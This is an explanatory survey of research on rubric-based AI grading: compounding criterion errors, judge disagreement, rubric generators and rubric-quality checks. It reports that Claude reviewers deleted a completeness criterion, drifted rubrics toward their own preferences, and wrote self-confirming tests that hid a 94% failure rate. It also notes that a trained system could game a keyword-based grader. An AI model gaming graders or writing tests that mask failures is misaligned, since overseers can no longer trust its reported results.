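Ten criteria that each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers together pass only 0.95¹⁰ of them, or about 60%. Someone reviewing the criteria one at a time would probably find nothing wrong with any of them. Asgari and colleagues found that multiplying the criteria's individual pass rates predicted the actual pass rate to within two points across 12 versions of the rubrics.

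A weighted average like HealthBench's penalizes correct answers much less than requiring every criterion to pass. If ten equally weighted criteria each wrongly fail a correct answer 5% of the time, its average score drops only from 100% to 95%. Allowing one failure also helps, because the chance of at most one wrongful failure in ten is 0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 91%. In the experiment, allowing one failure alone raised the pass rate of correct reports under one set of model-written rubrics from 5.6% to 69.4%.

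Allowing one failed criterion can also let bad reports through. In an enlarged set of reports on the payroll account, the hand-written criteria caught five flawed reports, but four failed only one criterion each and would pass under the looser rule. That rule works best when a rubric has unnecessary criteria and does the most harm when each criterion catches a different flaw.

An overly strict rubric can look good in testing because researchers often build test sets by planting errors, which leaves few correct answers. The model-written rubrics that passed 5.6% of correct reports caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Their accuracy would be 89% on a test set where 90% of reports were flawed, but only 52% on one split evenly between correct and flawed reports.

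### Answers labeled by people

Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on two public datasets with human labels. In SummEdits, annotators had marked whether a summary was consistent with the conversation it summarized. In RAGTruth, annotators had marked whether an answer or news summary contained anything its source text didn't support. Opus wrote ten general criteria for each dataset, in order of importance, and the judge used the first three, the first six or all ten.

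| | No rubric | 3 criteria | 6 criteria | 10 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits, good summaries passed | 91.1% | 86.3% | 79.5% | 76.7% |
| SummEdits, bad summaries caught | 76.0% | 77.4% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| RAGTruth, good answers passed | 80.6% | 77.5% | 55.6% | 41.2% |
| RAGTruth, bad answers caught | 88.1% | 92.5% | 96.2% | 95.0% |

The effect on SummEdits was modest. Ten criteria wrongly failed another 14% of the good summaries but caught another 8% of the bad ones, which might be acceptable for some purposes. On RAGTruth, they wrongly failed another 39% of the good answers and caught only another 7% of the bad ones.

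A criterion that forbids conclusions beyond what the source directly supports caused much of the damage on RAGTruth. The judge used it to fail more than half of the good answers to questions. For example, one answer said that Oracle has two chief executives because its founder stepped down from the post. The annotators accepted this answer, but the judge failed it on two criteria. That verdict is defensible, since a founder's departure doesn't explain why a company needs two successors. The human labels are gold answers too, and a stricter annotator might have rejected the answer as well.

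When the judge read the same ten criteria as a single paragraph and gave one overall verdict, 75% of the good answers passed. It seems a judge can overlook a borderline inference when it grades an answer as a whole, but not when failing any one criterion fails the answer.

### An omission that nobody had foreseen

For the enlarged set, Asgari and colleagues added one more real weakness to each inventory. In the payroll account, the new weakness was that the access keys for another storage account had not changed in 400 days. A report that had been correct was now incomplete. The hand-written rubrics caught none of the 12 incomplete reports, because the person who wrote the rubrics hadn't known about the new weaknesses.

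A different rubric caught all 12. Opus had revised its criteria after seeing 36 reports, labeled pass or fail, on four of the accounts. It made recommendations optional and added an open-ended criterion that the report mention every other weakness in the inventory. The labeled reports included the new weaknesses in those four accounts, so Opus had a strong hint that a report could fail by omitting a weakness. But the criterion also worked on the other eight accounts, whose new weaknesses Opus had not seen.

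The open-ended criterion works here because the judge can compare the report with a complete inventory. For a HealthBench criterion such as "mentions anything else the patient should know", the judge would have no such list and would have to rely on its own medical knowledge, as in reference-free judging.

Claude models then reviewed this rubric over four rounds, looking for ambiguity, gaps and anything a judge might misread. Opus deleted the open-ended criterion for nearly every account, calling it "the vague completeness check" in one note. The share of unforeseen omissions caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in the other. Sonnet turned the criterion into a closed list of known items, which also caught 25%. Haiku kept the criterion but sometimes wrote the expected answer into it, and its version caught 67%.

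Opus's deletion was understandable. The criterion in the payroll rubric gave key management as an example of what a report might miss, and the inventory Opus was reviewing contained no such weakness. Reviewers who haven't foreseen a problem will often think a criterion meant for unforeseen problems is unnecessary.

### Drift toward the reviser's standard

The same kind of review made the hand-written rubrics too strict. After four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed had fallen from 97% to 6% and 11% in two Opus runs, 6% with Haiku and 64% with Sonnet. Most of the new criteria required recommendations. Opus's final rubrics had 13 such criteria across the 12 accounts, compared with one at the start. The other set of rubrics had become too lenient about omissions, but in both cases review brought the rubrics closer to the reviewing model's own idea of a good report.

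Reviews also undid gains from human labels. On RAGTruth, revising the rubric using 48 labeled answers raised the share of good answers that passed from 43% to 71%, but one round of review without labels then lowered it to 46%.

The tests Opus wrote didn't reveal the problem. It wrote 72 test reports, each with an intended verdict, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of those verdicts in every round. But the rubric failed 94% of the correct reports. Opus had included recommendations in the test reports it meant to pass, so the tests contained the same mistake as the rubric.

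To find out which criteria the reviews had removed, Asgari and colleagues divided responsibility for each failed report equally among the criteria it failed. This equal split is the Shapley value, a method from game theory, because if the criteria were added to the rubric in random order, each one the report failed would be equally likely to be the first to change its verdict. A criterion gets credit for the flawed reports it fails and blame for the correct ones. Of the 186 criteria the reviews deleted, 78 had each been the only one to catch some flawed report, and only 2 had any blame.

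The researchers then tried accepting only some of the changes. They blocked the deletion of any criterion that was the only one to catch a flawed report, rejected new criteria that failed correct reports, and froze criteria that came from people or labeled examples. With these rules, nine of ten drifting rubrics stayed within five points of their original quality. The rules need labeled answers, and they can't measure the value of a criterion for a flaw that those answers don't contain. All the revising models were versions of Claude, so other models may not have the same preference for recommendations.

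People's criteria change as well. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that developers kept revising their criteria as they graded a model's outputs, because reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. The paper calls this criteria drift. Teachers do the same when they update a marking scheme after seeing common mistakes. These changes respond to new evidence, whereas Claude had seen no new reports or labels during its reviews. Even so, human drift means that early and late answers are graded by different standards unless someone regrades the early ones. It also limits a rubric's headroom, since a new system may produce answers that would have led the rubric's writers to choose different criteria.

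### Giving people and models the same information

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) compared rubrics written by people and by models more fairly. It collected 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in areas such as coding, science and safety, and a judge had to pick the answer people preferred. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and the judges wrote their own rubrics from the same requests.

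| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gap between scores with the judge's own rubric and with the human-written one was 27 points for DeepSeek and 22 to 28 points across seven judges. It would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, since Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that tend to mislead judges. Having models write more rubrics for each request didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two of the human-written criteria.

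Two people also judged 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. On the same pairs, Gemini scored 83% and 54%, respectively. Replacing human-written rubrics with Gemini's lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points, while replacing the human judges with Gemini lowered it by 7 to 9.

One request reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. Under the human-written criteria, an answer had to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric covered the arithmetic instead, so an answer that assumed 3% scored higher. The human standard is debatable, because an estimate with a clearly stated assumption could also be useful. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed most when context was missing. Human-written criteria may have an advantage here partly because people also chose the preferred answers.

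Even with human-written rubrics, the best judge was wrong on about 15% of the pairs. One of these mistakes was a verdict error. A criterion required a complete replacement for a piece of code, and the judge noted that one answer failed it but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

### Judges that apply the same criteria differently

The three judges in the cloud experiment agreed on 97–98% of individual criteria, but all three were Claude models. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from different developers with human experts, using expert-written criteria for finance and law tasks to grade answers from a small model during training. The experts agreed with 72% of the verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, 75% from Tencent's Hy4 preview, 82% from GPT-6 Astra and 83% from Claude Opus 5. Faults in the criteria may explain some of the disagreements, since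 the experts judged 13–15% of the items inapplicable when they had that option.

Judges also sometimes gave the same answer different scores when they graded it again. When Yin and colleagues had each judge grade the same 100 answers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave 76 of them the same total score every time, Claude Opus 5 gave 62 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash gave 40. The judges' average scores were closer together, at 26.9, 29.2 and 30.4 out of 100.

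The type of criterion probably explains part of the difference from the cloud experiment. A judge has little to interpret when checking whether a report mentions that logging is off, while a criterion in law or finance may require the judge to decide whether an explanation is adequate.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the choice of judge also affects training. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on the same rubrics, using a different judge to reward each copy's answers. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The gap between the best and worst trained models was slightly larger than the worst one's gain from training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with an answer key, scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

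These judges read the rubric and then gave each answer one overall rating, so they also had to decide how much each criterion mattered. A separate verdict on each criterion might have narrowed the spread. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the HealthBench answers, but the ranking was similar when Liu and colleagues used a judge from another developer.

The verdicts of some judges seem to depend little on a criterion's meaning, which would limit how much a better rubric can help. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and left the answers unchanged. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did in only 17% of the pairs with Gemma and 32% with LLaMA. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites. That could explain some of the missing reversals but probably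 not most of them.

### Turning a rubric into a program

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) used language models to translate general criteria, such as accuracy or clarity, into Python functions that score an answer. The model writes the functions once, and grading then needs no judge. Because the functions are ordinary programs, they always give the same verdict on the same answer. The fastest took about 0.009 seconds per comparison, while a language model took 1.7 seconds.

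Code can also express rules that are hard to write as a weighted list. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, for example, a program can switch to a separate set of rules that penalizes amoxicillin and rewards other antibiotics.

Dhole and colleagues tested how often each method preferred the better of two answers.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Best program | Judge with the written criteria | GPT-5.5 with no rubric |
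|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 255 | 53% | 52% | 64% |
| HelpSteer (general requests) | 300 | 75% | 62% | 79% |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 94 | 91% | 76% | 90% |

These results overstate the programs' accuracy, because each figure comes from whichever of nine versions scored highest on the test itself. The judge was also a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, giving yes-or-no verdicts. On ArgQuality, the even smaller Qwen3-14B scored 65% with yes-or-no verdicts and 90% when it rated each criterion from 1 to 10, so a better response format removes nearly all of the programs' advantage there. On HealthBench, the best program did little better than chance.

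A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Yin and colleagues found that removing the randomness from a judge's output made its verdicts more consistent but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%, compared with the same judge reasoning at length. A grading program has no randomness, but it repeats any mistakes its author made in writing it.

Some of those mistakes are easy to see in the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6's program for HealthBench sets the maximum accuracy score at 20 points, but the available points add up to only 19, so no answer can get full marks. Anyone who reads the code can correct this.

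Code that captures what a criterion means is harder to write. GPT-5.5's program for judging arguments relies on lists of words and phrases such as "because", "therefore" and "according to". A sound argument may use few of them, and a system trained against the program could raise its score by adding them to a bad argument.

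## Rubrics revised against attempted solutions

When Claude models revised rubrics in the cloud-security experiment, they had no new evidence. Attempts at the task can provide such evidence. If two attempts differ in a way that matters but get the same score, the rubric probably lacks a criterion. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic procedure built around this idea and tested on spreadsheets.

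### Four defects

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to add a Total column to a sheet of sales figures and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric requires a Total column, correct totals and no changes to other sheets. One agent puts a formula in each row, so the totals update whenever someone corrects a figure. Another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, which will be wrong after the first correction. Both get full marks, because no criterion distinguishes live formulas from pasted numbers.

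Hasanbeig and colleagues call such a rubric incomplete. They define three other defects, and each produces a pattern in the verdicts on the attempted solutions.

| Defect | Example | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | No criterion covers formulas versus pasted numbers | Attempts differ, but no verdict does |
| Unfair | A criterion requires one particular function, though others give the same total | Attempts that a reviewer considers correct fail it |
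| Uncheckable | "No changes to other sheets" leaves open whether restyling a heading counts | The verdict changes when the judge marks the same attempt again |
| Non-discriminating | Every attempt has a Total column | Every attempt gets the same verdict |

The last pattern is only a warning sign. Even if every agent in the sample left the other sheets alone, the rubric should still penalize an agent that changes them.

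### Solving, grading, comparing and repairing

RubricCraft takes a first rubric and improves it in a loop, with language models in every role:

1. Several agents attempt the task independently. They should vary in ability and method, because attempts that are all good or all bad get nearly the same verdicts and reveal little.
2. A grader checks every attempt against every criterion and cites the evidence for each verdict.
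3. An analyzer compares the attempts, looks for the four defects and estimates how much each one changes the scores.
4. A fixer rewords, adds, merges or deletes criteria, keeping the total number of points the same.

The loop repeats until the rubric passes the analyzer's checks or the rounds run out.

The test used 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of business spreadsheets. In a typical task, the benchmark compares 142 cells with a reference workbook and requires more than 6,000 others to stay unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each attempted every task. An output counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that had to change matched the reference.

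For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a simple rubric for each task from the instructions and the starting workbook. The simple rubrics passed 42.6% of the 312 wrong outputs, while RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5%. Of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checking program accepted, the simple rubrics failed 2.6% and RubricCraft's failed none.

Little of this improvement comes from the loop. The model that writes RubricCraft's first rubric has more detailed instructions, and it sees how the reference workbook differs from the starting one. The author of the simple rubric sees neither. A further test on GPT-6 Astra's outputs, 105 of which were wrong, separates the stages:

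| Rubric | Wrong outputs passed |
|---|---|
| Simple | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft, before any repair | 32.7% |
| RubricCraft, repaired using one model's attempts | 32.1% |
| RubricCraft, repaired using attempts from three model families | 40.6% |

Repairing rubrics based on one model's attempts made almost no difference. Most of the gain probably comes from showing the rubric's author something close to a gold answer. Building a rubric took about 14 model requests and 575,000 tokens on average, but a finished rubric can be used to grade any number of later systems.

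The information visible to the judge mattered about as much as the criteria. The submitted files contained formulas but no computed values. When the judge read them in that form, it passed 43–52% of Astra's wrong outputs under RubricCraft's rubrics. In one bond model, GPT-5.6 had recorded an entire $15,900 final payment as interest. Using the same rubric both times, the judge gave the bond model 4 out of 4 from the raw file and 2.7 from a copy with the values filled in.

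### When solvers agree against the reference

Repairs that drew on three model families let more wrong outputs through, as the last row of the table shows. But outputs were counted as wrong if they differed from the reference workbook, which was itself sometimes incorrect.

These repairs changed 20 rubrics that the single-model loop had accepted. Reviewer agents audited 19 of the changes and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 regressions and 4 neutral. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. On the affected tasks, the repaired rubrics passed 61% of Astra's supposedly wrong outputs, up from 11%. Part of that increase comes from correcting bad references, but part is real error, including accepting a mistake that all three solvers had made.

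The audit's results are encouraging but tentative, because the auditors were also language models and may share the solvers' mistakes. The study also graded the same outputs that the loop had used to validate the repairs, so the results are weak evidence of how the repaired rubrics would grade new outputs.

A sound solution can fail a check because it differs from the reference. For one buyout model, the instructions asked for formulas instead of typed-in values where appropriate, and the agent replaced a rate of 0.053 with a link to a cell that adds 0.018 and 0.035. The reference still has the typed number, so the benchmark's checker counted the link as an unwanted change, the first of 46 such mismatches. The submission failed even though all 21 cells it had to correct were right. It received full marks under RubricCraft's rubric, which accepted equivalent links.

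Agreement among solvers is weaker evidence against a reference when the solvers often make the same mistake. Suppose the reference is wrong on 10% of tasks, and three models all find the right answer on 60% of those. On tasks where the reference is right, each model errs 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three err on 1 in 1,000 of these tasks, so when they agree on an answer that contradicts the reference, the reference is wrong at least 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistake on 3% of these tasks, that figure falls to 69%.

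Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

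Using different model families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if they are not. The researchers then estimated 15 open models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share rose slightly.

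Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both must be wrong about one of the statements. But if both accept only the false statement, comparing their answers can't distinguish this error from agreement on the truth.

When attempted solutions agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference is therefore worth checking but shouldn't be overruled automatically. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) found 134 of 1,500 questions about images on which every model with a readable answer chose the same option, but the key gave a different one. The researchers treat these questions only as candidates for human review, because when two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared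 with 26–27% by chance.

### Looking beyond the attempts

Comparing attempts can uncover only what at least one attempt contains. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compare pairs of answers during a model's training and add criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. They make the limit an explicit rule by forbidding the model that writes the criteria to add any from its own knowledge.

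In the paper's example, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. One response adds that only carbon dioxide does this, which the paper treats as a good point that the rubric misses. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded this addition would reward a mistake. A comparison can show that two answers differ, but someone still has to know which is right. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which compares rubrics using pairs of model-written answers, acknowledges the same weakness, since the comparing model may misjudge answers whose quality it can't verify.

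Rubricon, the rubric generator by Tkachenko and colleagues, also looks for requirements that no attempt has met. It begins with five draft rubrics and a set of sample answers, some from a strong model (GPT-5.1) and some from a weak one (Llama-3.1-8B). For each criterion, it calculates

edge = share of strong-model answers that meet it − share of weak-model answers that meet it.

If four of five strong answers and one of three weak answers meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge, then adds useful criteria from the other drafts and any requirements in the prompt that the rubric doesn't cover. Two further steps search for gaps:

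- A model writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might miss. A reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric lists their faults, and another model call turns the relevant ones into criteria.
- A model writes an answer that meets every criterion. A reviewer that sees only the task and this answer lists what it still lacks, and the relevant omissions become criteria.

In one task, someone in a Nigerian village asks whether the anesthetic lidocaine is available locally. Rubricon searched for what an answer with full marks still lacked and added a criterion that the answer should warn against delaying emergency care to look for lidocaine nearby.

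Rubricon then removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that a model judges a weak or evasive answer could meet. It repeats the adding and removing once. The search for omissions can go beyond the sample answers, but it is limited by the reviewing model's knowledge, as reference-free judging is.

### Experts' rubrics as the test

To test Rubricon, Tkachenko and colleagues used its rubrics and expert-written ones to rank the same eight models' answers on four benchmarks. The two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. Choosing the draft with the highest average edge raised the correlation only from 0.359 to 0.364. The correlation reached 0.408 by the end of the first round, and the deliberately bad answers produced the largest single increase.

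This test can't show that a generated rubric is better than the experts' rubric. If Rubricon correctly rewarded something the experts had forgotten, its ranking could differ more from theirs, which would lower its score. One of the four benchmarks is HealthBench, where even physicians' own answers score poorly under the physicians' rubrics.

For a HealthBench question about a friend whose throat swelled after eating peanuts, Rubricon added a criterion against stating with certainty that the friend has anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. It later removed this criterion and six others, and the correlation with the physicians' ranking rose from 0.420 to 0.925. The physicians' rubric doesn't address certainty about the diagnosis. Removing the criterion was probably right, since blunt wording is useful in an emergency. But the correlation would also have risen if Rubricon had removed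 a sound criterion that the physicians had overlooked and that had changed the order of the answers.

Rubricon's advantage nearly disappears when its rubrics are tested against human preferences. On the difficult answer pairs in RubricBench, they matched the human preference 59.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the next-best method, a difference well within the margin of error.

The edge calculation is also circular, because it assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, which is what a rubric is supposed to measure. If the stronger model tends to write longer answers, criteria that reward extra detail will have a positive edge, and a criterion that rewards brevity may have a negative one. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, introduced the filter that Rubricon adapts. They warn that it can fail where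 people prefer caution, brevity or well-judged uncertainty, and recommend replacing it or switching it off there.

Tests with known right answers at least partly avoid both problems. On JudgeBench, a GPT-4o judge was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone, and 73.3% with the rubrics that Shen and colleagues generated. GPT-4o wrote those last rubrics after seeing sample answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the samples came only from GPT-4o, accuracy was 62.3%. Much of the gain may therefore come from Gemini's knowledge reaching the judge through the criteria, in which case the rubric partly serves as a reference answer.

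Rezaei and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with human-written rubrics and with versions that their method extended. The extended rubrics raised its score from 36.2% to 38.1% on GPQA Diamond's science questions and from 79.9% to 80.5% on school mathematics problems. These gains are small, but measuring them doesn't depend on agreement with an expert's rubric.

### Designing for better systems

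Tkachenko and colleagues explicitly aim to leave room in their rubrics for stronger future models to score higher. Some of the eight models they tested were newer than GPT-5.1, which wrote the rubrics. But the eight also included much weaker models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so a rubric could rank them fairly well without separating the best from one another. The researchers say it is unclear whether the rubrics will work for models beyond those they tested.

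The edge calculation works against this aim. A criterion that no current model meets has an edge of 0 − 0 = 0, the same as one that every model meets. It therefore lowers a draft's average edge and makes Rubricon less likely to choose that draft, although it could be the criterion that separates the next generation of models. The later steps partly compensate, because they can add such criteria and the −0.10 cutoff doesn't remove them. RubricCraft would flag the same criterion as non-discriminating, so its fixer also needs a reason to keep it that doesn't depend on current scores.

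### What a rubric's text can reveal

Some rubric defects are visible without any attempted solutions or answer key. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine, including vague wording, duplicate criteria, several requirements bundled into one criterion, and points that an answer can earn by padding. They call the list RIFT. To test whether measurements of a rubric could identify its defects, they turned 60 expert-written rubrics into 720 damaged versions, each with one of eight defects. They tested the ninth, badly chosen weights, separately.

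They calculated 17 measures from each rubric and its task. For one of these, five simulated experts vote on whether a criterion is essential. If n of N experts say yes, the criterion scores

(n − N/2)/(N/2),

so four votes out of five give 0.6 and two give −0.2. From the changes in all 17 measures, a simple statistical model identified the fault 75.0% of the time in the 480 versions with half their criteria damaged, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to read the rubrics and name the fault, was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound.

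That comparison favors the statistical model, which used the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original, while Claude saw only one version. In practice, nobody has a perfect original to compare with, and real rubrics may have several faults at once.

The check on weights needs no original. Suppose a rubric for a decision memo gives 5 points each for the filename, a statistic and clear headings, but only 1 for the right recommendation. A memo that recommends the wrong decision can still score 15/16, or 94%. Of the 48 expert-written rubrics that Aich and colleagues could score this way, 10 tended to give more weight to criteria that the panel, GPT-5.5 playing five roles, rated less essential. The panel may have misjudged some of these rubrics.

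An automatic quality score can also reward bad rubrics. When the researchers merged separate criteria into one, the average relevance of the criteria rose, because each merged criterion covered more of the task. A rubric generator trained to maximize this score would learn to bundle requirements, which makes partial credit impossible.

Omissions remain the hardest fault to detect from a rubric's text. When the researchers deleted criteria, the clearest sign was that the rubric had fewer of them than the original, but a reviewer of a new rubric doesn't know how many it should have. Comparing the criteria with the instructions can reveal a missing requirement only if the instructions state it, and the spreadsheet user's instructions never mentioned live formulas.
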